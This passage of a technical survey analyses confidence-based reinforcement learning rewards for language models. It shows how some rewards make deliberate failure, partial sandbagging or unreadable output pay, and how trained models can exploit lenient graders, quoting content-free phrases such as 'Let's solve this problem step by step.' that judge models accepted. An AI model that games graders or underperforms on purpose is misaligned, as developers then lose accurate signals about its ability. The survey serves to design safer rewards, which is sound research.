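For Brier rewards, the threshold depends only on the ratio between the two weights. If the Brier term has weight k, then

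W(p) = kp[p − (1 − λ/k)],

and the giving-up threshold is 1 − λ/k whenever k is larger than λ. A pure Brier reward has λ = 0 and a threshold of 1, so giving up beats every attempt that could fail. At λ = k the threshold reaches 0.

Being able to tell hard questions from easy ones can also give a model a reason to give up on the hard ones. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the rest, and the Brier term counts double. If it can't tell them apart, it treats every question as having a 60% chance and earns 0.12 by trying, which is more than the 0 it would earn by giving up. If it can, honest attempts earn 0.72 on the easy questions and −0.12 on the hard ones, an average of 0.30. Giving up on the hard questions raises the average reward to 0.36 and lowers accuracy from 60% to 45%.

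### Why a bounded scoring rule is not enough

In their abstract, Damani and colleagues extend their guarantee to any similar reward with a bounded, proper scoring rule. They state the condition more precisely in the appendix, where boundedness guarantees that some finite λ is large enough. Developers still have to choose such a λ. The doubled Brier score, for example, is bounded but fails below p = 0.25 when λ = 1. The spherical score, another bounded rule that the paper lists, needs a λ of at least 1, as the Brier score does, and at least 2 if doubled.

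The reward does not have to be bounded either. Tan and colleagues tested a reward they call the Brier-log hybrid, which gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a confidence of 1 earns minus infinity, but the best-effort condition still holds because a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence. The log version fails because the penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 0, and no finite reward for correctness can make up for that.

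Clipping the log score removes the infinity. If the program treats any confidence below 0.01 as 0.01 and any above 0.99 as 0.99, the condition requires λ to be at least ln 99, or about 4.6. If developers leave λ at 1, clipping only lowers the reward for nonsense from 0 to −0.01 and the giving-up threshold from 0.648 to 0.642.

Shrinking the log term has a larger effect. With λ = 1 and weight k on the log term, W rises once p exceeds 1/(1 + e^(1/k)). This threshold is 0.269 for k = 1, 0.119 for k = 0.5 and about 0.00005 for k = 0.1. The threshold never reaches 0, because the penalty on a correct answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 0.

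Combining the two completely removes the incentive to fail on purpose. If the lowest possible confidence is ε, the best-effort condition holds for every p as long as k is at most 1/ln((1 − ε)/ε). Tan and colleagues used a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which satisfies the condition for confidences above 1/203. Their models reported whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the program converted these to confidences no lower than 1/202. At that confidence a correct answer earns exactly 0 and a wrong one earns −0.0009, so a model gains nothing by failing on purpose.

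In the middle of the range, this shrunken score still penalises false reports about as much as RLCR does. Reporting 0.9 when p = 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.029, compared with 0.04 under RLCR. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* derives a clipped log reward with the largest weight that the condition allows. Under this reward, correct and wrong answers both earn 0 at the lowest confidence, and they earn 1 and −1 at the highest, the same four values as in RLCR.

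### Failing on a fraction of attempts

A model can profit from a reward that breaks the condition by giving up only some of the time. Tan and colleagues describe a model that could be right with probability c but would earn more if that probability were some lower value r. It can make a genuine attempt with probability r/c, write gibberish otherwise, and report confidence r every time. It is then right with probability r, so its reports are calibrated and it earns W(r).

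For example, under the doubled Brier reward with c = 0.25, honest attempts earn −0.125 on average. A model that attempts one question in five, answers the rest with gibberish and always reports 0.05 averages −0.045. If it instead reports 0.25 for the genuine attempts and 0 for the gibberish, it averages −0.025. A model that answers every question with gibberish and reports 0 earns 0.

With separate labels, each additional gibberish answer raises the average reward by the same amount, so training can move from honest attempts to total failure in small steps, even where a slightly worse answer would have earned less.

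The usual measures of confidence can improve as a model learns to give up on questions. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly and always reports 0.3, so its calibration error is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. If it gives up on a random half of the questions and reports 0 for those, its calibration error stays at 0 and its AUROC rises to 0.79, while its accuracy falls from 30% to 15%. Tan and colleagues warn that a model may give up on only some of the questions, and developers may miss this if overall accuracy rises during training.

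### A general form for safe rewards

The reward for correctness need not be a constant. Tan and colleagues let the reward be any smooth function f(q) for a correct answer and g(q) for a wrong one, and find all the pairs that encourage both honesty and effort. With a slight change of notation, the pairs are

f(q) = f₀ + ∫₀^q (1 − x)m(x) dx

g(q) = g₀ − ∫₀^q x·m(x) dx,

where m is continuous and never negative, the integrals are finite, and f₀ is at least as large as g₀.

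The function m sets how strongly the reward responds to a change in reported confidence near each value x. When the report rises slightly above x, the reward for a correct answer goes up in proportion to 1 − x and the reward for a wrong one goes down in proportion to x. For a model with p = x, the expected gain and loss cancel. Raising the report increases the expected reward if p is higher than x and decreases it if p is lower. If m is positive everywhere, the model maximizes its expected reward only by reporting p.

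The best-effort condition requires f₀, the reward for a correct answer at a confidence of 0, to be at least g₀, the reward for a wrong answer at the same confidence. As confidence increases, f can only rise and g can only fall, so if the condition holds at 0, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence. RLCR meets the condition because both answers earn 0 at a confidence of 0. Doubling the Brier term violates it, because the correct answer then earns −1 and the wrong one 0.

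Several familiar rewards come from simple choices of m. RLCR has m = 2, and the correctness-only reward has m = 0 with f₀ = 1 and g₀ = 0. The Brier-log hybrid has m = 1/(1 − x). The log score would need m = 1/[x(1 − x)], but then the integral for f is infinite near 0, so no constant can fix the unclipped version.

### Building the same rewards from abstention thresholds

Averaging over users with different confidence thresholds leads to the RLCR reward, and the method also works more generally. Tan and colleagues start from the same marking scheme, which penalizes a wrong answer by t/(1 − t), and credit it to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

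Each threshold t can be treated as a separate exam, which the model answers if its reported confidence q is above t and otherwise skips. If each exam has weight w(t), the total reward is

f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt for a correct answer

g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong one.

A student can't benefit from failing deliberately under this total, because deliberate failure doesn't help on any of the individual exams. Abstaining earns 0, a surely wrong answer can't earn more than that, and a better chance of being right never lowers the best expected mark. Deliberate failure doesn't help under any other weighted sum of such exams either.

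Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every smooth reward that encourages both honesty and effort is a weighted sum of this kind, plus constants that favour correct answers at least as much as wrong ones. The conditions on f and g therefore describe the same set of rewards as the imaginary exams.

Each reward corresponds to a different weighting w(t) of the exams' thresholds. RLCR uses w(t) = 2(1 − t), so cautious users with high thresholds count for less. Equal weights produce the Brier-log hybrid, which penalizes confident errors much more heavily. The log reward would need weights proportional to 1/t, which add up to infinity near t = 0. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by leaving out thresholds too close to 0 or 1, which gives its clipped log reward.

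### Giving up on purpose below a chosen confidence

A developer may prefer an admission of ignorance to a guess, for instance where a wrong guess would spread a falsehood. For this case, Tan and colleagues start with a safe reward, then subtract f(a) from the reward for correct answers and g(a) from the reward for wrong ones. Here a is a chosen confidence, which they describe as the level below which abstaining is better than attempting an answer.

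The cutoff changes if the grader counts an abstention as a wrong answer. In RLCR, the subtraction changes W(p) from p² to (p − a)², which falls until p = a and then rises, so the best-effort condition holds only above a. Abstaining with a confidence of 0 earns a², and an honest attempt earns more only when p is above 2a. With a = 0.3, the model does best to abstain whenever its chance of being correct is below 60%. A developer who wants it to abstain below 30% can set a to 0.15, but it is simpler to keep the ordinary Brier term and lower λ to 0.7.

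Neither version makes the model say "I don't know", because a false date with a confidence of 0 earns just as much. A developer who wants an explicit admission has to reward it separately.

### The weak incentive on nearly hopeless questions

A reward can satisfy the best-effort condition and still give the model almost no incentive to try when a correct answer is unlikely. Under RLCR, W(p) = p², which is nearly flat close to 0. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 5% increases the average reward by only 0.0024, while raising it from 61% to 65% increases the average reward by about 0.05. Under the correctness-only reward, an improvement of four percentage points always adds 0.04.

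Giving up on a question with a 5% chance therefore lowers the model's expected reward by only 0.0025, and a small penalty for trying can make giving up score higher than trying. If developers also subtract 0.01 for the extra text of a genuine attempt, giving up scores higher whenever p² is below 0.01, which brings back a giving-up threshold at p = 0.1. The flatness of p² near zero could also slow learning, since the model gains little from attempting questions that it almost never gets right now but might master with practice.

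Other safe rewards give more for improvement on hard questions, but they also tend to penalise misreported confidence less. Tan and colleagues designed a family of rewards that penalise slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence. The most extreme one they tested, Overconfidence-1000, is close to the correctness-only reward. The following table compares it with four others, all of which satisfy the best-effort condition.

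| Reward | Gain from raising p from 0.01 to 0.05 | Cost of reporting 0.9 when p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.040 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| Correctness and half the Brier score | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.001 | 0.130 |

Halving the Brier term looks like the best compromise here. It rewards improvement on hard questions almost as much as Overconfidence-1000 does, and penalizes the exaggerated report about five times as much. It also leaves a margin of safety, because a correct answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0.5 more than a wrong answer with the same confidence, whereas under RLCR the two earn the same.

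## Errors in grading and in reading the answer

If a reward meets the best-effort condition, an answer that is more likely to be labeled 1 never has a lower expected reward. But the graders that assign these labels make mistakes, so an answer's chance of being labeled 1 can be far from the probability that it is correct.

### What an honest report means when the grader errs

Let a be the false-accept rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and b the false-reject rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer earns the label 1 with probability 1 − b, and a wrong one earns it with probability a. The overall probability of acceptance is

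r = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a,

and under a strictly proper rule r is the best report.

Suppose a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of correct ones. A model with a 90% chance of being correct does best by reporting 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.77. If its chance is only 10%, the best report is 0.13. The grader's errors lower the best report for answers that are likely to be correct and raise it slightly for answers that are very unlikely to be. Developers who know both error rates can recover the model's actual chance of being correct by subtracting the rate of accepted wrong answers from the report and dividing by 1 minus the sum of the two rates, which here gives (0.77 − 0.05)/0.8 = 0.9.

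The correction works only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on every kind of answer, and a model can drift towards the kinds that the grader judges badly. Suppose that answers in a certain style are right 5% of the time, but the grader accepts 90% of them, right or wrong. The report that scores best is then 0.9. A developer who measures calibration with the same grader will find a calibration error of 0, although confidence exceeds true accuracy by 0.85. The correction also fails here, because 1 − a − b is 0 and acceptance carries no information about correctness.

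When the grader is accurate, the RLCR reward for an honest report averages p², where p is the probability that the answer is correct. If an unreliable grader marks the answer correct with probability r, the RLCR reward for reporting r averages r², while the correctness-only reward averages r.

| Rise in acceptance probability | Gain under correctness-only reward | Gain under RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
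| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Both rewards favour the same exploits, since r² rises whenever r does. But the slope of r² is 2r, so once r is above 0.5, RLCR rewards further exploitation of the grader more steeply than the correctness-only reward does. Moving from genuine attempts that pass 60% of the time to a trick that passes 90% of the time gains 0.30 under the correctness-only reward and 0.45 under RLCR.

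RLCR may also make a model slower to learn a trick that exploits grading errors. If the model gives an empty answer with a confidence of 0.1, its reward is 0.19 if the grader accepts the answer and −0.01 if the grader rejects it, a difference of only 0.2. At a confidence of 0.9, the difference is 1.8. A trick that the model first uses with low confidence therefore gets little reinforcement until the reported confidence rises.

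### How often graders are wrong

Rule-based graders, which compare strings or parse mathematical expressions, mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) traces these false rejections mainly to ordinary language in the response or reference answer, and argues that they slow training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds that false rejections become more common as the trained model gets stronger. The false-reject rate can therefore rise during training, which lowers the confidence that maximizes expected reward for an equally good answer.

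Looser grading rules also accept some wrong answers. For HotpotQA, Tan and colleagues accepted an answer if its ROUGE-1 score, a measure of how many words it shares with the reference, was above 0.7. "University of North Carolina" shares three of its four words with "University of South Carolina", so it scores 0.75 and passes. The same rule rejects "JFK" as a match for "John F. Kennedy" because they have no words in common.

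Language models can recognise differently worded answers as equivalent, so they often make better graders on ordinary responses. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B reached 95.24% agreement on a benchmark for graders. An agreement rate doesn't show whether the errors are false acceptances, which raise the best confidence to report, or false rejections, which lower it. If half the answers in such a test were correct, the remaining 4.76% could mean that the grader accepted 9.5% of wrong answers and rejected no correct ones, or that it rejected 9.5% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model with p = 0.7 would do best by reporting 0.73 in the first case and 0.63 in the second.

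A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is also a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers a model learns to give during training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed for this reason. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the reference answer and the response, and replied yes or no. The model being trained came to write responses of fewer than 30 tokens that contained only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the grader consistently accepted them.

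Zhao and colleagues then tested graders on ten responses that contained no answer, including a blank space, a colon and the word for "solution" in several languages. The table shows the share of these responses that each grader accepted on a benchmark covering many subjects. Omni-Judge is a model trained for grading, and Master-RM-7B is the grader that Zhao and colleagues built to resist these responses.

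| Grader | Average over the ten responses | Most accepted response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With Qwen2.5-72B as the grader, the most accepted response was "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which it accepted 70.5% of the time. Under both rewards, writing only that sentence has a higher expected reward than a genuine attempt on any question where the attempt has less than a 70.5% chance of acceptance. RLCR would give the sentence an average reward of about 0.50 if the model reported a confidence of 0.705.

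These graders date from 2024 and 2025. The rates vary with the questions as well as the grader. On a second benchmark, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time. General-Verifier, another specialised grader, accepted a blank space for 66.8% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition questions. A low rate on one benchmark is weak evidence that a grader is safe to train against.

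Zhao and colleagues found that larger graders were often more vulnerable than mid-sized ones. Asking the grader to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help, but leaving the question out of its instructions reduced the problem substantially. They trained their own graders on 160,000 graded responses plus 20,000 opening sentences from model solutions, with every opening sentence labelled as wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version still agreed closely with human judgments on 500 ordinary responses (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It also resisted phrases that were not in its training data, but a fixed list of ten phrases is a much easier test than a long training run, which can keep turning up new ones.

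*From Accuracy to Robustness* also finds that model-based graders are easier to exploit than rule-based ones, and that exploiting them inflates the training reward without improving the model. It recommends rules where they rarely accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, and rules combined with a model elsewhere. Among model-based graders, it favours those that classify an answer directly over those that write out a verdict.

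### Whether confidence rewards have led to grader exploits

There seems to be no published case of a model learning to exploit a grader under a confidence reward. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues describe happened under a correctness-only reward, and neither Damani and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues report a grader exploit in their training runs. The prediction that RLCR would strengthen an established exploit is therefore based only on the algebra. Training models under each reward against a grader known to accept empty responses, then checking their answers with a more reliable grader, could test it.

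The main confidence studies gave their models little opportunity to exploit a grader. Damani and colleagues used exact string matching for HotpotQA and a rule-based checker for mathematics. They started with more than 250,000 mathematics problems, dropped those that a small Llama model solved more than 70% of the time, and kept only problems with numerical answers. A program could check the remaining 15,000 almost perfectly. Tan and colleagues tried to remove yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from one of their mathematics datasets because the reference answers often did not match the question's format.

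Filtering reduces noise by leaving out the questions that are hardest to grade. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* found that the choice between a rule-based and a model-based grader made little difference when models trained on numerical and other simple answers, but a large difference when the answers were complex mathematical objects. Good calibration on numerical problems is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on tasks such as proofs or open-ended questions, which need a more flexible grader.

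Damani and colleagues used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to grade their finished models on four other datasets. Zhao and colleagues found that a Llama 3 model of the same size accepted, on average, 55.0% of the empty responses it was given. Damani and colleagues didn't train any model against their grader, so none could learn to exploit it, but its mistakes would still affect the reported accuracy and calibration.

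Tan and colleagues acknowledge that grading noise may affect confidence reports. Their instructions to two of the models may have encouraged this. The instructions define confidence as the probability that the answer is correct, but also tell the model to consider "ambiguities in answer or grading" when analysing its uncertainty, and to score as many points as possible. A model that lowers its confidence because it expects a strict grader is therefore following part of the instructions.

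### When the program cannot read the response

Before grading, the extractor has to find an answer and a confidence in the model's text. If it fails, the program still has to assign a reward. A reward of 0, which may seem neutral, is the highest possible under a pure Brier penalty, so unreadable output scores higher than any honest report that leaves any doubt.

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns just as much, but only a model forecasting its own success can use that trick. A model forecasting outside events can still exploit unreadable output. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using the Brier reward alone. The model could not influence the events, but it could fail to state a probability. During training,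 the researchers gave a reward of −1, the worst Brier reward, to any response without a readable probability.

For evaluation, Turtel and colleagues gave such responses a milder score of −0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5. A forecaster who reports honestly never gains by failing to answer, because an honest report scores at least −0.25 on average. But an overconfident forecaster who reports 0.95 for events that happen 60% of the time averages −0.36, and would score better by not answering. With the milder penalty, failures to answer can therefore hide some of a model's overconfidence.

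The paper also describes a check under which a formatting error "zeroes the reward", but it doesn't explain how this fits with the −1 for unreadable forecasts. If the zero replaced the whole reward, a formatting error would earn the best score available.

Under RLCR, an unreadable response that earns 0 does no better than an honest report, which earns p² on average. But it can outscore an overconfident report, and models often start out overconfident. With p = 0.3 and a reported confidence of 0.95, the average reward is −0.33. If most responses in a GRPO group are like this and one is unreadable, training will often reinforce the unreadable one, although an honest report would have earned more on average than either.

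A subtler mistake is to drop the Brier term when the confidence is missing but still give the point for a correct answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct then earns p on average if it omits its confidence, but only p² if it reports it honestly. At p = 0.7, these rewards are 0.70 and 0.49. The difference peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5, so a format reward must exceed 0.25 to make the model state its confidence at every p.

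Replacing every missing confidence with a fixed number, such as 0.5, is safer. A model that omits its confidence then earns the same score as if it had reported 0.5, which never beats an honest report. But a developer who later reads the records may mistake the filled-in values for real expressions of doubt.

Tan and colleagues used a harsher default, replacing an invalid confidence with the worst possible value, which is 0 for a correct answer and 100 for a wrong one. Under RLCR, the model then earns about −(1 − p) on average, at least 0.75 less than it would for an honest report. For models that responded in JSON, the program treated an unreadable answer as wrong with a confidence of 100.

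The extractor can also misread the scale. Damani and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 1 in training, and Tan and colleagues for a whole number from 0 to 100, so "1" means certainty in the first system and 1% in the second. A program that tried to support both scales by dividing only numbers above 1 by 100 would read 2 as 2% but 1 as certainty.

Evaluators can give a model a second chance to produce a readable answer, because the result isn't used to update the model. When Damani and colleagues could not extract an answer, they added a sentence stating that thinking time was over and had the model complete it. Tan and colleagues also asked again, with a limit of 64 tokens for mathematics so that the model couldn't continue solving the problem. Asking again separates a model's knowledge from its ability to follow a format, but the evaluation results can then hide extraction failures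 that affected training.

### Several answers, or none

Some graders accept a response if the reference answer appears anywhere in the answer field. A model that is unsure when the Suez Canal opened could then list five years. If their probabilities are 0.3, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, the list has an 80% chance of containing the correct year. Under RLCR, the average reward is 0.64 for the list with a confidence of 0.8, and 0.09 for the best single year. The confidence is accurate for the list, but the user still doesn't know which year to believe.

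Exact matching and word-overlap scores that penalise extra words both reject such lists. A length limit is much less effective. Tan and colleagues gave some of their models a bonus for keeping the answer to 1,000 characters or fewer, which is enough room to list well over a hundred years.

A response can also contain several complete answer fields. If the program accepts the response when any of them is correct, it again rewards the model for repeated guesses. In evaluation, Tan and colleagues used only the last valid field. This prevents the program from choosing whichever answer is right, and a model that corrects itself gets credit for its final answer.

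Responses such as "Unknown" are a separate problem because it isn't clear what their confidence should refer to. If the grader marks them wrong, a confidence of 0 scores best. Near the end of one training run by Tan and colleagues, the model answered one question eight times with phrases such as "Unknown" or "Not provided", each with a confidence of 0. These reports accurately forecast the grader's label, but they are odd as statements to a user, since the model may have high confidence that it can't answer the question.

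The alternative is to accept "not enough information" as correct when the needed material is missing, which makes the best confidence report close to 1. But this can reward a model for not giving an answer it could have got right. In one of the datasets that Tan and colleagues used, a third of the questions came without either of the relevant passages. A small model they trained for correctness alone answered 21% of those questions correctly, from memory or by guessing. Under RLCR, attempting an answer with a 21% chance of being right, and reporting that confidence, earns 0.04 on average, while a "not enough information" that is always accepted earns 1 if reported with full confidence.

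A careless grader might accept a model's statement that it lacks information as correct on every question, including the answerable ones. The model could then earn the maximum reward without answering anything, and its confidence of 1 would look perfectly calibrated. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should state with full confidence that it lacks information, or speculate with a confidence near 0 and point out what is missing.

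### Floors in the log score

Setting a minimum probability prevents infinite penalties under the log score, but it can make the score improper. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search dated news articles and forecast events with two or more possible outcomes. When they used the log score, their program replaced any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome with 0.001, so the reward never fell below ln 0.001, or −6.91.

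Suppose one outcome has a probability of 0.9995 and the other 0.0005. If the unlikely outcome happens, the forecaster's reward is −6.91 whether it reported 0.0005 or 0 for that outcome. If the likely outcome happens, reporting 1 gives a slightly higher reward than reporting 0.9995. The false report of 1 and 0 therefore gets about 0.0005 more reward on average than the honest one.

This false report gains because the program scores it as if its two probabilities were 1 and 0.001, which add up to more than 1. The excess raises the forecaster's score, and it grows with the number of outcomes. If one outcome has a probability of 0.95 and a hundred others have 0.0005 each, reporting 1 for the first and 0 for the rest gains about 0.049, roughly a hundred times as much as in the first example.

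The flaw matters most with many outcomes, but the counterexample that Ye and colleagues give needs only two, so the flaw also affects confidence reports, where the outcomes are "right" and "wrong". Rounding a small probability down to 0 can raise a forecaster's expected score even when that probability is up to about 2.7 times the floor. The forecaster loses a little if that outcome happens but gains more, on average, from the probability moved elsewhere. With a floor of 0.01 on each outcome, a model with more than about a 97.3% chance of being right gets its best expected score by reporting 100% confidence.

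Clipping the confidence itself avoids the problem. If the program changes a report of 1 to 0.99 before computing either score, the probabilities for right and wrong are 0.99 and 0.01, which still add up to 1. An honest report of 0.995 also becomes 0.99, so exaggerating gains nothing. The rule remains proper, although all reports beyond the same limit now get the same score. With three or more outcomes, the program can raise any probability below a set minimum to that minimum and scale down the others proportionally so that the total is 1, repeating the step if another probability falls below the minimum.

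The Brier score needs no floor because it is already bounded. Ye and colleagues used it for their main experiments and used the log score to compare ways of rescaling rewards. Rescaling is part of the training algorithm and is a separate source of distortion.

### Format penalties and guard-rails

Ye and colleagues added a penalty for badly formatted forecasts. Three checks require that the answer is valid JSON, that every probability is a number, and that the probabilities add up to between 0.95 and 1.05. The model loses a third of a point for failing one check and 1 point for failing all three. It can lose up to another half point for calling tools that don't exist.

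If the program can still recover a usable forecast, it rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and scores them as usual. Otherwise it gives the worst possible score, which is −2 because the multi-outcome Brier score sums the squared errors across all outcomes. A missing answer also fails the three format checks, so its total reward is −3 even if every tool call was valid.

In some runs, the model kept a notebook from one forecast date to the next, and half of the answer check covered the notebook. One requirement was that the notebook agree with the submitted forecast. This penalized the model for recording one probability for later use and submitting another for scoring.

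Ye and colleagues prove that these penalties don't change which forecasts are best, provided that an ideal forecaster can pass every check. The penalties can only lower the reward for invalid output, so the ideal forecaster still earns the maximum. They point out that the proof covers only this optimum. The penalties can still affect the course of training, and a higher total reward during training doesn't necessarily mean better forecasts.

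The model trained by Turtel and colleagues sometimes wrote nonsense around a readable probability. Some responses switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence, and others broke off words or left out parts of sentences. The Brier reward depends only on the number, so it doesn't discourage this. The researchers added penalties in proportion to the amount of non-English text and gibberish, a fixed penalty for giving no explanation, and an optional bonus for a good one. They also truncated responses at 16,000 characters before checking them.

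With these safeguards, gibberish became less common, but some broken phrases remained. The bonus for explanations also adds a second grader, which makes errors of its own. A model could raise its reward by writing explanations that this grader scores highly, even if they had no bearing on the forecast.

Format rewards can exceed the reward for the answer. For one model, Tan and colleagues gave up to 2.8 points for a short answer, correct tags and a valid confidence, while a correct answer earned at most 1 point under RLCR. For another model, they needed a format reward of 5 to make training less likely to collapse. In GRPO, such a bonus has no effect once every response in a group earns it. Damani and colleagues gave their format reward the same weight as their calibration reward, and their trained models followed the required layout almost perfectly.

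Models that follow the answer format in training don't always follow it in evaluation. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 3 (4B) on difficult mathematics problems, at least 90% of its responses followed the format at the end of training. In evaluation, the models trained with three of the rewards gave invalid responses more than half the time, and these models showed the most anomalous drops in accuracy and shifts in calibration. Tan and colleagues suggest that long responses may have hit the length limit, or that the less random sampling used in evaluation no longer suited the trained model.

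The confidence term can't be the whole explanation for such a drop in accuracy, because one of the three rewards depended only on correctness, and under that reward a wrong or unreadable answer never earns more than a correct one. Developers who saw only the average scores could take the drop for deliberate failure.

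## Confidence reports that are calibrated but uninformative

A model's confidence can be accurate on average without helping anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right and reports 0.6 every time. Its calibration error is 0, but its AUROC is only 0.5, and its reports don't help a user identify the four wrong answers.

Suppose a second model gets the same six right but reports 0.8 for five answers, four of which are right, and 0.4 for the other five, two of which are right. A third model separates the same two groups but reports 0.9 and 0.3, which exaggerates the difference.

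| Reports | Calibration error | AUROC | Average Brier score | Average RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 for five, 0.4 for five | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 for five, 0.3 for five | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

A strictly proper rule therefore doesn't favour the constant report. Its Brier score is the worst of all, behind even that of the exaggerated reports, which have the worst calibration error. A constant report equal to the model's accuracy always has a Brier score of accuracy × (1 − accuracy), here 0.24. This is a useful benchmark, because a model that scores no better would have done at least as well by reporting its average accuracy every time.

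### Gaming or incomplete learning

Whether a constant report counts as gaming depends on the reward. If the reward measures average calibration, for example by penalising the calibration error of a whole batch, the constant report earns the maximum, and the model gains no reward by reporting higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Developers create the same problem if they train with a proper rule but then select the version of the model with the lowest calibration error.

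Under the Brier score or RLCR, a model that could separate the two groups in the example loses 0.04 per answer by reporting 0.6 throughout. If it still does so after training, it has not fully learned to maximise the reward. If it can't tell the ten questions apart, 0.6 is the honest report.

Other signals can show whether a model has information about its correctness that its stated confidence leaves out. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with a reward for correctness only, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, and a second model trained to predict correctness from its responses reached 0.66, so the information was available but missing from the stated confidence.

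A nearly constant report can also look calibrated by coincidence. That same model reported between 85% and 100% on every dataset. Its calibration looked good on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, because it was right about 90% of the time. The same range of reports gave an error of 0.37 on HotpotQA.

### Reports that start out concentrated

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence values that the model sometimes reports, and many models start out reporting very few different values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled responses from three open models to about 37,000 mathematics questions, with ten responses per question. All three models mostly reported a few high values, whether their answers were right or wrong. Fewer than 5% of the reported values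 were below 0.5.

Wang and colleagues then trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with the RLCR reward. Under this reward and two other confidence rewards, calibration error fell during training from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. They conclude that the model mostly moved its reports among a few dominant values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

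The trained model's confidence changed little with difficulty. It answered 90.8% of questions correctly on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 51.8% on the harder MinervaMath, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percentage points lower on MinervaMath. Pooling results across benchmarks can hide this failure. In an equal mix of the two, a constant report of 0.71 would have a calibration error of about 0 overall and about 0.20 on each benchmark.

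The test results are more favourable than the training curves. Average AUROC across eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 after. The gain varied by benchmark, from 0.82 to 0.94 on the 2024 AIME competition but only from 0.61 to 0.62 on MinervaMath. The training curves may look worse because training skipped questions whose sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect, which are probably the easiest to separate by confidence.

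Wang and colleagues explain the persistent concentration with a short calculation. Suppose the model picks its confidence from a fixed list of values. It gives each value a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Let πᵢ be the probability that it reports the value cᵢ, uᵢ the average Brier reward for that report, and J the average reward over everything the model might report. The slope of J with respect to the logit of cᵢ is

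πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

The factor in brackets is the advantage of cᵢ over the model's usual reports. It is multiplied by πᵢ, so the push towards cᵢ is weak if the model rarely reports that value, even when its advantage is large.

Suppose a question has p = 0.3 and a model reports 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.3 in the rest. The two reports earn −0.63 and −0.21 on average, so the honest report of 0.3 is much better, but the slope for it is only 0.004. If the model gave each report half the time, the slope would be 0.11, about 25 times as large. When only 1% of responses give the honest report, 92% of groups of eight responses, the size Wang and colleagues used, would not contain it.

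This argument implies that learning will start slowly, not that it will stall permanently. Training pushes harder toward the better report as that report becomes more common, so the model might still learn to give it if trained for longer than the 160 steps used in these runs. The calculation also treats each question separately, although a language model can apply what it learns on one question to others.

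### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

To remedy this, Wang and colleagues propose a stage of supervised training, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question and replaced the confidence in each response with a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness label. Because 61% of these targets were exactly 0 or 1, they selected the same number of examples for each of 100 target values. They trained the model on the confidence in all the selected responses, but on the reasoning and answers only in the correct ones, so it was not trained to produce wrong solutions.

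Starting RLCR from this stage cut the average calibration error on the mathematics benchmarks from 0.14 to 0.09 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On MinervaMath, AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.73. Accuracy also rose slightly on average. On eight benchmarks outside mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.18, but AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. The wider range of reports may not explain all of this improvement, because the extra stage also gives the model thousands of answers labelled right or wrong.

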